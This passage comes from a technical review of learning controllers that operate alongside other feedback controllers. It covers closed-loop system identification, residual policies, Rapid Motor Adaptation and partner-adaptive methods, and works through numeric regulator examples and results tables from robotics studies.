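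The new controller can also change the behavior that the engineer measured. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this problem for a car and a pedestrian. The car's safety margin depends on how uncertain the pedestrian's path is, but that path depends on how the car drives. The paper's method starts with a large margin, runs the car, measures the pedestrians' reactions, calculates a new margin and repeats. The large initial margin makes the first measurements safer, but each round still requires running the controller among real neighbors.

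Gradual widening instead addresses the risk that training will fail if it starts with the full range. The policy-gradient paper by Fujinami and colleagues gives an exact version for linear systems. Training first multiplies every system's response by a factor below 1, which makes all of them easy to stabilize, and then raises the factor to 1 in stages. The method can find a controller that stabilizes all the sampled systems without starting from one.

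Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, widened the randomization ranges step by step when training a controller for a cart that swings a pendulum upright. Their first controller, trained without randomization, switched the motor so violently that it broke the cart's plastic wheels within two seconds. The final controller succeeded in every trial, but a filter that smoothed the motor commands and the choice to randomize the parameters that mattered most also contributed to that result.

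Widening the range slowly makes training easier but does not change how well a fixed gain can perform. Whether the regulator trains on the full range of 0 to 1.8 from the start or reaches it gradually, its safest gain is still 0.1, and it needs 44 steps when no neighbor is present.

### Policies that use context or memory

As with the population of one idle and one correcting neighbor, a learner with memory can avoid much of this cost by identifying its neighbor. From its own gain and one change in the error, it can calculate

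k_n = 1 − k − x'/x

Suppose K = 1.8 and the learner starts with a cautious gain of k = 0.1. If the error goes from 1 to 0.9, the neighbor is idle, and the learner switches to k = 1. If the error goes to −0.9, the neighbor's gain is 1.8, and the learner switches to k = −0.8 to offset the neighbor's overcorrection. Either way, the error reaches zero after two steps, compared with 44 for the fixed gain.

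This works even for ranges that no fixed gain can handle. If the neighbor's gain is 3, a learner that starts with k = 0 measures the error going from 1 to −2, then switches to k = −2, which removes the error. But the error doubles in size first, and real equipment might shut down before the second step.

Iannotta and colleagues tested the idea on a real robot arm that pushed a box to a target. A second network, the context estimator, condensed recent states and actions into a short summary, the context, and passed it to the policy. They trained this network to predict the simulator's true parameters, to help predict the next state, or to increase the policy's reward directly. They compared the resulting policies with an ordinary randomized policy that received only the current observation. They trained each kind of policy three times, and each trained policy made 60 pushes in each of two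 tests. The box's mass and the surface varied in both tests, and the position of the load inside the box also varied in the second.

| Policy | Success rate, first test | Success rate, second test |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 69% | 32% |
| Context trained on true parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Context trained on next-state prediction | 78% | 48% |
| Context trained on reward | 78% | 31% |

Of the three methods, only next-state prediction gave a clear benefit in the second test. Training on the true parameters barely changed the success rate and gave a lower average reward than using no context. Training on reward gave erratic results. The best of its three runs succeeded in 63% of pushes, while another never learned the task properly even in simulation. The claim in the paper's abstract that context-aware policies did better in all settings is true of the best method in each setting but not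 of every method.

The pendulum results are more favorable. With gravity, length and mass all varying, the best context method scored −382, about the same as the policy given the true values. Short histories usually worked slightly better than long ones. Iannotta and colleagues suggest that a policy waiting for a long history has to make its early decisions with incomplete information.

These experiments varied at most four physical parameters, all constant within an episode. They didn't compare a separate context network with a policy that has its own memory, so it remains unclear which is better. The evidence for memory comes from earlier work, such as Peng and colleagues' pushing robot, and from Chen and colleagues' theoretical guarantees, which depend on the policy having memory.

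A neighbor is harder to identify than the mass of a box. In the regulator example, a disturbance of 0.3 during the first step shifts the estimated gain by 0.3, so the next pole is 0.3 or −0.3 instead of 0. The learner also gets no information while the error is zero. If a technician replaced the neighbor then, the learner would respond to the next disturbance with the wrong gain. If the neighbor is estimating the learner's gain at the same time, each one's estimate can be out of date as soon as it is made.

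## Identifying a system that already contains other feedback controllers

A learner with memory identifies a neighboring controller after deployment. An engineer can also try to identify it before training by calibrating the simulator with recordings of the real system. Akkaya and colleagues calibrated their simulator this way for a robot hand that worked alone, but a power line or a chemical plant usually has other controllers running during the recording.

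Engineers often cannot switch off the existing controllers to identify a system. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture at Linköping University, explains that the system may be unstable without feedback, that interrupting normal operation may cost too much, or that the feedback may be an inherent part of the system. The engineer then has to use closed-loop data, which is recorded while the feedback is active. Such data can lead an engineer to mistake the effective plant, which includes the effects of the other controllers, for the physical plant. It can also bias the estimate, because the feedback carries noise back into the input.

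### Mistaking the effective plant for the physical one

Let G be the physical equipment's response, meaning its output per unit of input, and let C be the neighbor's gain. The engineer adds a test signal r to the input and records the output y. The neighbor subtracts Cy from the input, so

y = G(r − Cy), which gives y = [G / (1 + GC)] r

With G = 2 and C = 0.5, the output equals the test signal, so the equipment appears to have a response of 1 instead of 2. *A Dual System-Level Parameterization for Identification from Closed-Loop Data* (Srivastava, Yin and colleagues, 2023) derives the same expression for systems with many inputs and outputs.

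In the regulator example, a neighbor with a gain of 0.8 gives

x' = x + u − 0.8x = 0.2x + u

An engineer who records only x and u finds a coefficient of 0.2 on x, although the physical line has a coefficient of 1. The model fits the data perfectly, and more data would not change the estimate.

A controller tuned to this model uses k = 0.2, like the learner that trained beside a simulated neighbor with a gain of 0.8, and it has the same weakness. If someone switches the neighbor off, the true coefficient changes to 1 and the pole is 0.8. If a technician retunes the neighbor to a gain of 1.9, the coefficient changes to −0.9, the pole is −1.1, and errors grow. Randomizing the coefficient around its estimate, say from 0.1 to 0.3, covers neither case.

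Adding a neighbor model to this simulator would count the neighbor twice. The simulated coefficient would become 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and training would favor k = −0.6, which pushes in the wrong direction. On the real line, the pole would then be 1 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. The simulator would look more realistic but produce a worse controller than it would without the neighbor model.

### How feedback biases the estimate

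The engineer can avoid this mistake by recording the total input u, including the neighbor's correction, and comparing it with y. But the output usually also contains noise v, such as voltage changes caused by customers switching appliances on and off:

u = r − Cy

y = Gu + v

When v rises, y rises and the neighbor lowers u. Low inputs therefore tend to accompany high outputs, and this pattern comes from the neighbor's rule rather than from the equipment. Solving the two equations gives

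u = (r − Cv) / (1 + GC)

y = (Gr + v) / (1 + GC)

A common way to estimate G, spectral analysis, averages the product of y and u and divides it by the average power of u. The test signal and the noise are unrelated, so their product averages to zero. The factor 1 + GC cancels, which leaves

estimate = (GΦr − C̄Φv) / (Φr + |C|²Φv)

where Φr is the power of the test signal and Φv is the power of the noise. Engineers repeat this calculation at each frequency, using complex numbers for G and C so that they can describe delays as well as sizes. C̄ is the complex conjugate of C, which equals C when C is an ordinary real number. Enqvist's slide has the same formula with a minus sign in the denominator, but the lecture's own expression for the power of u requires a plus.

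For G = 2 and C = 0.5, the estimates are:

| Noise power relative to test signal power | Estimate of G |
|---|---|
| No noise | 2 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 16 | −1.2 |
| No test signal | −2 |

When the noise has four times the power of the test signal, the equipment appears to have no effect. With no test signal, the estimate is −1/C, which depends only on the neighbor's rule. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) gives the same limit for other standard methods. A longer recording doesn't help, because the averages converge to these wrong values. Ordinary operating logs are especially risky because they often contain no deliberate test signal.

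Even without bias, closed-loop data may not contain enough information to choose between models. Suppose an older controller applied u = −0.1x beside the neighbor with a gain of 0.8. The models x' = 0.2x + u and x' = 0.11x + 0.1u then both predict x' = 0.1x. The first model is correct and gives k = 0.2, but the second gives k = 1.1, which would put the real system's pole at −0.9. Adding a test signal to u distinguishes the two models, because u is then no longer a fixed multiple of x.

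### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Engineers have three main ways to deal with the bias. The direct method fits a model of both the equipment and the noise to u and y, as if there were no feedback. The engineer doesn't need to know the neighbor's rule, however complicated it is. The estimate converges to the true system if the test signal varies enough and the model can describe both the equipment and the noise. In Enqvist's example, with 10,000 samples from a system under feedback, a model with the correct form for the system but no noise model gave a biased estimate. Adding a suitable noise model made the estimate accurate.

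Even if the noise model is imperfect, the bias is small when little of the input comes from noise passed through the feedback, or when the input is strong compared with the noise. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) gives a similar condition for models of power grid loads, which is that external disturbances must be large relative to those inside the load.

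The indirect method estimates the response from r to y, then uses the known value of C to solve for G. In the example, the measured response is 1, so G = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The noise is unrelated to r, so it doesn't bias the estimate, but an error in C does. If the engineer thinks C is 0.6, the estimate becomes 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Enqvist notes that ignoring saturation, a limit on the controller's output, causes the same kind of error.

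In the joint input–output method, the engineer measures how both y and u respond to r. Those responses are G/(1 + GC) = 1 and 1/(1 + GC) = 0.5, so the engineer can divide the first by the second to get G = 2 without knowing C. A two-stage version first estimates the part of u that comes from r, then uses it as the input when fitting G. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) finds a significant bias with the direct method and recommends the ratio instead. It calls the ratio an indirect method, so the names vary across fields.

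| Method | Signals to record | What else the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | u and y | A model that can describe the noise as well as the equipment |
| Indirect | r and y | The exact rule of every controller in the loop |
| Joint input–output | r, u and y | Feedback that is close to linear |

Enqvist says the indirect and joint methods are typically less precise than a direct method with a good noise model. Strong feedback makes all three less precise. In *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024) study simple versions of the methods with a repeating test signal. Without noise, all three give the correct answer. With a little noise and a single experiment, the variance of each estimate is roughly proportional to |1 + GC|². If G = 2 and C = 0.5, the variance is four times what it would be without feedback. If GC = 9, it is a hundred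 times the variance without feedback, and the test signal would have to be ten times as strong to compensate. A regulator that holds the voltage steady also suppresses the test signal, which makes the equipment beside it harder to identify.

### Networks of controllers

With several controllers, the engineer also has to decide which signals to record. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (Van den Hof, Dankers and Weerts, 2017) describes a network in which each signal is the sum of noise, a possible test signal and contributions from other signals, which arrive through links called modules. Its simplest example has two control loops, each with its own input and output, where each input can also affect the other loop's output. To estimate these cross-effects, the engineer records both inputs and fits each output to the two inputs together. The direct method again needs a good noise model. A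 network version of the two-stage method doesn't, because it uses only the part of each input that comes from test signals.

In the regulator example, recording the neighbor's command w isn't enough by itself. Suppose the engineer fits

x' = ax + bu + cw

Since w is always −0.8x, the data determine only a − 0.8c. The correct values a = 1 and c = 1 fit no better than a = 0.2 and c = 0, even with a test signal in u. Adding a test signal to w would make it possible to estimate a and c separately. Knowing that the two regulators act on the line with equal strength would also be enough, because the test signal in u gives b = 1, so c must also be 1 and a must be 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.

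In a larger network, the simplest way to recover the module from signal A to signal B is to record every signal that acts directly on B. Van den Hof and colleagues explain that the engineer can leave some out if every other route from A to B, and every loop from B back to itself, still passes through a recorded input. The direct method also requires that there are no confounding variables, which are unrecorded disturbances that reach both an input and the output by unrecorded routes. For example, rain can slow two cars at once, and an engineer who leaves it out of the model can mistake the shared slowdown for one driver's reaction to the other.

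In one example network, four signals act directly on the output. Recording three of them blocks all the necessary routes and loops, but the disturbance on the fourth is then a confounding variable. The direct method therefore needs all four signals, while the two-stage method can work with three if there are enough test signals.

*Prediction Error Method for Identification of Subnetworks of Dynamical Systems* (Galvão da Mata, Hansson and Andersen, 2026) proposes a different rule for identifying part of a network. The engineer treats signals entering that part from outside as recorded inputs. Some of these signals are reactions to the part itself, and the engineer must be able to work out that reaction from earlier recordings. Otherwise, the engineer adds neighboring modules to the model until this is possible, which in the worst case means modeling the whole network.

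In the paper's example, the engineer wants to identify three of seven modules. Only one signal leaves those three and can affect them again through the other four, so recording that signal and the inputs is enough. The method can need fewer internal recordings than earlier methods, and is most useful when few signals pass between the modules being identified and the rest of the system. It assumes that all the modules are linear and that the disturbances inside the identified group are separate from those outside it.

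### Neural closed-loop identification

Closed-loop data also show that the controllers in use keep the real system stable. A model fitted to the data may not have this property, in which case the simulated system can become unstable beside a controller that works well in reality. For linear systems, Srivastava and colleagues' method guarantees that the known controller stabilizes the identified model. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, extended this guarantee to neural networks with a method called Internal Controller Identification (ICI). Their model is

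ŷ = S(û − K(ŷ))

where û is the model's input, ŷ is its output, K is a copy of the known controller and S is a trainable network that is always stable.

In the regulator example, K(x) is −0.8x. Training S to predict x from the test signal gives the effective plant, x' = 0.2x + input. The formula then replaces that input with û + 0.8x:

x' = 0.2x + û + 0.8x = x + û

This is the physical line. S learns the effective plant, and the copy of the controller cancels the neighbor's reaction.

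A later and longer study, *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, October 2026), proves that every stable S gives a model that K stabilizes, provided that K is stable and small changes in its input cause only proportionately small changes in its output. Conversely, every system that K stabilizes corresponds to exactly one S. Training can therefore adjust S freely as long as S stays stable. The guarantee covers only K, the controller that was running during the recording, so a learner trained on the model later could still be unstable beside the real system.

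The method has a direct version, which trains on the recorded input u, and an indirect version, which trains on the test signal r. For linear systems, the indirect version converges to the true system under the usual conditions. For nonlinear systems, some bias remains, roughly proportional to the square of the noise when the noise is small.

Meroi and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated system that is unstable without its controller. In 25% of 40 training runs, an ordinary network trained by the direct method produced a model that the controller failed to stabilize. This never happened with either version of ICI. But the direct version of ICI missed the system's main feature, because it learned a model that was stable on its own. The indirect version reproduced the instability.

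A second test used a simulated robot that a controller steers toward a target. The table compares each model with the true robot, first without the controller and then with it. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means a prediction no better than always predicting the average output.

| Model | Weak test signal, without controller | Weak test signal, with controller | Strong noise, without controller | Strong noise, with controller |
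|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, direct | −170.1 | 86.0 | −36.2 | 43.5 |
| ICI, direct | −27.6 | 95.3 | −7.0 | 87.8 |
| ICI, indirect | 64.4 | 96.5 | 60.9 | 82.7 |

With strong noise, the direct version of ICI scored best when tested with the controller, although its model of the robot alone was less accurate than a constant prediction. Testing a model with the original controller mainly checks the effective plant. Landau and colleagues similarly warn that validating a model in closed loop depends on the controller. The scores without the controller matter more if a simulator is meant for training beside new or changed automated systems.

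When the robot crossed patches of high friction, a model that received a friction map scored 86.6 on unfamiliar terrain, while a model without the map scored 42.2. Making the model without the map 15 times larger didn't help. Similarly, giving a model the known settings of a neighboring controller may be more useful than making the model larger, though Meroi and colleagues didn't test this.

With only four noisy recordings of a robot whose friction had increased, ordinary training fitted the noise and scored 67.7. A model trained before the friction increased scored 86.6 without adjustment. A training method that stayed close to this earlier model scored about 85. This method also provides an upper limit on the expected prediction error that holds with 90% probability, but the limit applies to an idealized version of the method and not exactly to the network in use.

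These results make ICI a promising way to build simulators of nonlinear equipment. However, all the tests were run in simulation, and the engineer knew the controller's exact rule. An operator may know the rule for its own regulators, but rarely for another company's product, and no such rule is available for a human driver.

### Nonlinear, unknown and learning neighbors

If the neighboring controller is nonlinear, the effective plant depends on the size of the test signal. The regulator described earlier has a gain of 0.8 for errors below 1 and 1.9 for larger ones, so the coefficient is 0.2 in a test with small errors and −0.9 in one with large errors. A linear model fitted to data from both tests gives a value in between, which is wrong for both. The test therefore has to cover the errors that the learned controller will encounter in operation, including large ones that may be unsafe to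 create on purpose.

Theory offers less guidance on which signals to record in nonlinear networks. *Nonlinear identifiability of directed acyclic graphs with partial excitation and measurement* (2024) and *Identification of Nonlinear Acyclic Networks in Continuous Time from Nonzero Initial Conditions* (2026) address this question, but only for networks without loops. Two controllers that react to each other form a loop, so these results don't apply to them.

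If the neighbor's rule is unknown, the engineer can't use the indirect method or ICI. The direct method still works if the engineer can record the neighbor's commands and model the noise. The engineer can also identify the neighbor as another module. The learner's test signal moves x, and the engineer can find the gain of 0.8 from the recorded response of w. The simulator can then represent the equipment and the neighbor separately, letting the engineer switch the neighbor off, replace it or randomize its gain within a range fitted to the data.

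A neighbor that learns may change during the recording. Meroi and colleagues allow the controller to vary over time, but only if the engineer knows how it varies. The other methods described here generally assume a fixed neighbor. If the neighbor's gain is 0.8 in the first half of a recording and 1.2 in the second, the effective coefficient changes from 0.2 to −0.2. A single fit to the whole recording gives about 0, which is wrong for both halves.

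Two controllers that identify each other can also keep changing forever. Suppose both regulators start idle. Each measures a coefficient of 1 and installs a gain of 1, so the pole becomes −1. Each then measures a coefficient of 0 and switches off, and the cycle starts again. If they take turns instead, the first installs a gain of 1, and the second measures a coefficient of 0 and stays idle. Holding one controller fixed while identifying the other avoids this cycle, but requires their owners to agree.

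### Choosing what to measure

Injecting a test signal is the most generally useful step because it reduces the bias and helps separate models that would otherwise fit equally well. The signal has to be unrelated to the noise and strong enough to remain visible despite the neighboring controller's corrections. The signal also disturbs the system. In Boroujeni and colleagues' robot experiment, a stronger signal helped every method explain the robot's motion better but pushed the robot further off its path.

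Recording the neighbors' commands is worthwhile if the simulator will need to represent different neighbors. This is easiest in a plant with a single operator. On a road, the engineer can usually record only how the other cars move, and on a public network link, a sender measures only delays and losses. The recorded commands must also vary for reasons other than the learner's measurements, unless the engineer already knows how strongly those commands affect the system.

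If neither is practical, the engineer can identify the effective plant and use it with the understanding that it includes the neighbor's response. This is reasonable if the neighbor rarely changes, and k = 0.2 is then the right gain. The engineer should record the neighbor's settings and software version with the model, avoid adding a second model of the neighbor, and repeat the identification whenever someone retunes, replaces or switches off the neighbor. The learner's performance can also reveal an unreported change. With k = 0.2, an error should disappear in one step, so if errors start to shrink by only a fifth per step, the neighbor has probably stopped responding.

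## Residual policies and online adaptation that absorb a neighbor's behavior

Calibration happens before training, so it can go out of date when someone retunes or replaces a neighbor. Residual learning and online adaptation instead correct for whatever the real system does, without needing a model of the neighbor. If a neighbor is active while the correction is being learned, the correction also reflects the neighbor's reactions.

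### Corrections to a controller's action

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, independently developed the same kind of learned correction as Johannink and colleagues and set out the learning problem exactly. Let T(s, a, s') be the probability that action a takes the system from state s to state s', and let π be the existing controller. The learned part then faces a system with

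T_π(s, a, s') = T(s, π(s) + a, s')

The existing controller is now part of the system, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the residual. The last layer of the residual network starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves exactly as it did before.

In one simulated test by Silver and colleagues, a hand-designed policy pushed a block to a target. When they cut the friction from 1.0 to 0.18, it pushed the block off the table. After a million simulation steps, the policy with a residual could bring the block to the target at the lower friction, while a policy that learned from scratch hadn't yet touched it.

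A neighbor's action can enter the formula in the same place. If the neighbor adds w(s) to the learner's action, the residual trains on T(s, π(s) + w(s) + a, s'). Only the sum of π and w affects the outcome, so training cannot separate the engineer's controller from the neighbor's action.

In the regulator example, suppose the existing controller has a gain of 1 and the neighbor has a gain of 0.8. The best residual is +0.8x, which reduces the learner's total gain to 0.2. The same residual is best for a line that has no neighbor but where errors shrink by 80% per step on their own, so no one can tell from the trained network which situation produced it. If someone later switches the neighbor off, the controller will correct errors far more slowly than it would have without the residual.

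In the closest experiment, Johannink and colleagues added a constant bias to the robot's commands. In simulation, the hand-designed controller did worse as the bias grew, while the combined controller did about as well as before. Training also succeeded on the real robot with a bias. A constant push from a neighboring machine would be indistinguishable from this bias to the residual policy. The results do not cover a neighbor whose push depends on what the robot does.

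*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) replaces the hand-designed controller with a person. The learned policy receives the person's command, which removes much of the ambiguity, and adds a correction to it. Similarly, a regulator that could read the neighbor's command w before acting could apply u = −x − w and remove the error in one step beside any neighbor, including one that had just been switched off. This requires both commands to pass through the same software, which is unlikely when another company owns the neighbor.

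### Corrections to the simulator

A residual can also correct the simulator. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, used this approach to teach a humanoid robot athletic movements:

1. They trained policies in an ordinary simulator to imitate human movements.
2. They ran the policies on the real robot and recorded its states and actions.
3. They started the simulator from a recorded state and applied the recorded action plus a learned correction. The correction earned reward for bringing the next simulated state close to the recorded one, with a penalty for large corrections.
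4. They froze the correction, built it into the simulator and trained the policies further.
5. They ran the retrained policies on the real robot without the correction.

The average error in the robot's body position fell from 61 to 50 millimeters for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimeters for a movement that wasn't in the recordings. Two robots broke during data collection. A correction for all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded clips, so the team corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips.

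Suppose an engineer applied this method to the regulator, using a simulator with no neighbor and recordings made beside a neighbor with a gain of 0.8. The learned correction would be −0.8x, which adds the neighbor's effect to the simulator, whereas the controller's residual of +0.8x cancels that effect. The corrected simulator would then reproduce the effective plant, which the engineer could mistake for the physical line, as in calibration. This is an inference from how the method works, because Gao and colleagues tested only one robot at a time.

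The correction acts only through the robot's own joints, so it can also wrongly model a neighbor's effect as a fault in those joints. If a person had been pushing the robot's shoulder during the recordings, an ankle correction would have had to reproduce the push as an ankle fault.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

A frozen residual stays the same when the neighbor changes, while online adaptation can follow the change. Shi likens policies that adapt in this way to adaptive control, an older branch of engineering in which a controller adjusts itself while it runs. Much of the current work builds on Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed for a four-legged robot. It works as follows:

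1. In simulation, 17 numbers describe conditions that the real robot can't measure directly, such as friction, payload and motor strength. An encoder network compresses them into a code of eight numbers.
2. A policy receives this code along with the robot's state and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the code keeps whatever helps the policy choose its actions. Together they act as a teacher.
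3. A student network learns to predict the code from the last half second of states and actions. The simulator supplies the correct code at every step. The simulated robot walks using the student's own estimates, so the training data include the stumbles that bad estimates cause.
4. On the real robot, the student replaces the encoder. It updates the code about 10 times a second, while the policy acts 100 times a second using the latest code.

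The real robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It got down the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although the simulator had no stairs. Earlier methods needed several minutes of data from the real robot to adapt to a new setting.

Kumar and colleagues point out that the code doesn't have to describe the world correctly, as long as it leads to the right action. Two parameters that have the same effect on the measurements can share a code. For example, the neighbor with a gain of 0.8 and the line that damps 80% of each error by itself can share one, since a gain of 0.2 is right for both. If the neighbor switches off, the history changes, and the student can respond with a new code.

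This works only for conditions that resemble those in training. Suppose the simulator had no neighbors and varied the line so that, without control, 80 to 120% of an error remained after each step. Beside a neighbor with a gain of 1.9, the real system would turn an error of 1 into −0.9. The student would still output a code, but no code represents that behavior.

A neighbor also breaks an assumption behind the two update rates. Kumar and colleagues say the student's slower updates don't hurt performance because the code changes relatively rarely in practice. That assumption is reasonable for a payload, but a neighbor can change its behavior within a few steps, and may do so because the robot has just adapted.

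### Successors to RMA

Two methods from 2026 change what the code describes. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* infers a description of the robot's body, including its payload, the range of each joint and whether a joint has locked. *CoRMA*, a method for robots that assemble parts, replaces the long list of physical parameters with a short description of contact, such as whether two parts have touched and how likely they are to jam. *DexFormer*, also from 2026, has no separate student and instead trains one policy, which uses its own history, on many randomly generated robot hands.

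*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) adds another layer of adaptation by continuing to update the controller during operation. Under changed payloads and terrain, RMA did better than the same policy with its adaptation switched off, and RMA with these extra updates did best.

*TAM* (2026) applies adaptation after the policy by adjusting the torques sent to the motors. In real pushing tests, this improved both an ordinary policy and an RMA policy, but the ordinary policy still performed better with it than the RMA policy did. The RMA policy had trained with stronger randomization and turned the gripper a total of 250 degrees, compared with 334 for the ordinary policy, which *TAM* interprets as a more conservative way of pushing. A policy that adapts can therefore still be cautious because it trained on a wide range of conditions.

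These methods adapt to the robot's body, the ground or the objects it handles. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation* (2023) describes RMA's hidden conditions more broadly, as anything that may vary during operation, including outside disturbances. A neighbor fits that description, but its behavior can depend on the robot's actions, unlike an ordinary disturbance such as wind.

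### Histories that contain a partner

Robots that help people carry things provide the best evidence that a controller can infer a partner's behavior from recent history. *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) trains a humanoid that senses only its own body. The humanoid tends to follow a person who pushes on its hand or arm, but stands firm when pushed on its torso or legs. *COACT* (2026) trains a robot beside a simulated partner that reacts to the object's motion with limited force, and the trained robot doesn't measure the partner's force.

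Song, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Whole-Body Coordination for Human–Humanoid Collaborative Transport*, use a simulated person who pushes harder the further the motion is from what the person wants:

force = K × (desired motion − actual motion), up to a limit

This has the same form as the neighboring regulator's rule. A teacher policy observes the forces and the object's motion, and a student policy with memory then learns to give the same commands using only the robot's joint and body measurements.

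The student needs memory because the force disappears once the robot moves as the person wants. A robot that set its speed in proportion to the current force would then slow down, so the person would have to keep pushing. In tests with real people, Song and colleagues' robot needed much less guiding force during sustained carrying, and could get through narrow doorways and tip out containers. The experiments support the claim that a policy can use history to detect a reacting partner, at least when the simulator included a similar partner during training.

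*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) tests RMA's approach with unfamiliar partners. In the simplest task, a robot arm moves a simulated person to a hidden target. On contact, the person pushes at a right angle to the target's direction, so the robot can infer the direction from the push. The 36 training partners had targets in three quarters of a circle, and the 12 test partners had theirs in the remaining quarter.

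Every method worked with partners like those in training. With the test partners, RMA did significantly worse than PALM, He and colleagues' method, which builds its code by predicting the partner's next movement. He and colleagues suspect that hand-chosen parameters, such as a target's position, carry too little information about how a partner behaves. PALM can also keep learning beside a new partner, because it needs only the movements it observes. But with the test partners, PALM earned only 38% of the reward of a policy that was given the target, compared with 72% with familiar partners. All the partners were simulated, and the researchers expect PALM to fail with an adversarial one.

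### Learning the partner's strategy

Some methods model the partner separately instead of mixing it with everything else in the history. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a robot defended a goal in air hockey against a second robot, which always aimed away from where the first had last blocked. An encoder turned the previous round into a code for the opponent's next strategy. A second network had to predict the next round's movements and rewards from that code, so the code had to contain useful information about the opponent.

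The robot blocked 91% of the last 100 shots in training, compared with 44% for the same learning algorithm without a code. Blocks on the left earned a bonus, and the robot also learned to influence its opponent, steering it into shooting left 41% of the time.

This version blocked with the edge of its paddle, which made it too brittle to play against people. Against one human expert, Xie and colleagues instead used a version that predicted the opponent without trying to influence them. That version blocked 29 of 40 shots, while the policy without a code blocked 18.

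Xie and colleagues assume that a strategy stays constant within a round, but *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) drops that assumption. Its method, TALENTS, trains a network on recorded games of Overcooked and clusters the partners' behavior. The learner trains with generated partners from each cluster and is given the partner's cluster. With a new partner, TALENTS uses each cluster to predict the partner's next action and gives more weight to the clusters that predict well.

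TALENTS then redistributes a small share of the weight equally among all clusters, so none of them gets close to zero. Suppose there are two clusters, A and B, and each action is four times as likely under the right one as under the wrong one. The partner behaves like A for 100 actions, then switches to B. Without sharing, the weights need about 100 more actions to reverse. If the method shares 2% of the weight at every step, B has the larger weight after three actions.

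The table gives average scores with 12 unfamiliar artificial partners. GAMMA generates varied partners but doesn't identify the one it is playing with. The last column shows scores for a learner trained directly against the original population.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

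TALENTS did best in three kitchens, though its lead over direct training in Ring is within the margin of error. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks have strictly separate duties, many of the generated partners were too unskilled for the learner to earn much reward. The test partners had the same kind of training as the population behind these scores, which probably helped all three methods. In a study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either alternative.

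The paper also says that with an entirely new partner, TALENTS does no worse than the best response to the closest known strategy. The mathematical guarantee covers how well the method predicts the partner's actions, not the reward. In a control loop, the closest known strategy may not be close enough. If a regulator has responses for neighbors with gains of 0 and 0.8 and is paired with one whose gain is 1.9, the closest match is 0.8, so the regulator uses k = 0.2 and the error grows, as in the calibration example.

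### Several controllers that adapt at once

Suppose N regulators share a line, and S is the sum of their gains. An error disappears in one step when S = 1. Each regulator can work out S from how the last error changed, since x' = (1 − S)x. Each one then moves its own gain part of the way toward closing the gap:

new gain = old gain + η(1 − S)

The step size η is the share of the gap that each regulator tries to close. Since all N regulators respond to the same gap, the total changes by N times as much:

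S' = S + Nη(1 − S), which gives 1 − S' = (1 − Nη)(1 − S)

A single regulator with η = 1 closes the gap in one update. If two such regulators start from S = 0.6, the total alternates between 1.4 and 0.6, much like the two regulators that kept identifying each other. With three, S goes from 0.6 to 1.8, then −0.6, then 4.2, and continues to diverge. The gap shrinks only if 1 − Nη is between −1 and 1, so Nη must be below 2.

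| Regulators N | Step size η | Nη | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Closes in one update |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Changes sign forever |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Closes in one update |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | Doubles at each update |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Halves at each update |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2 | Changes sign forever |

Each regulator follows a sensible rule and would pass any test on its own. A step size of 0.25 looks cautious and works with up to seven regulators, but fails with eight. Old information makes the limit stricter, so Nη has to be below 1 if each regulator uses a value of S from one update earlier. RMA's student works from half a second of history, so its estimates are also partly out of date.

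The rule also doesn't determine how the regulators divide the work. They all change their gains by the same amount, so any differences between the gains persist. With η = 0.5, two regulators that start with gains of 0.5 and 0.1 end with 0.7 and 0.3.

Learned adapters are more complicated than this rule, and the experiments with RMA, PALM and TALENTS don't show whether such adapters have the same limit, because each tested one adapting controller at a time. Xie and colleagues' opponent changed its strategy, but by a simple fixed rule. They warn that their assumption of predictable strategies can fail when the other agent also uses reinforcement learning.

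### Finding and limiting what a correction has absorbed

An engineer can find how much of a correction is due to the neighbor by fitting the correction twice, once with the neighbor running and once with it switched off. In the regulator example, the residual is +0.8x with the neighbor on and zero with it off, so the difference is the neighbor's gain. If the neighbor has to stay on, its owner could instead raise its gain slightly, say from 0.8 to 0.9, which should raise the residual to +0.9x. With an adapting policy, the engineer can compare the codes, but the numbers in a code have no fixed meaning, so the comparison may show only that something changed. None of the studies above tried this method, so it is an inference from the equations.

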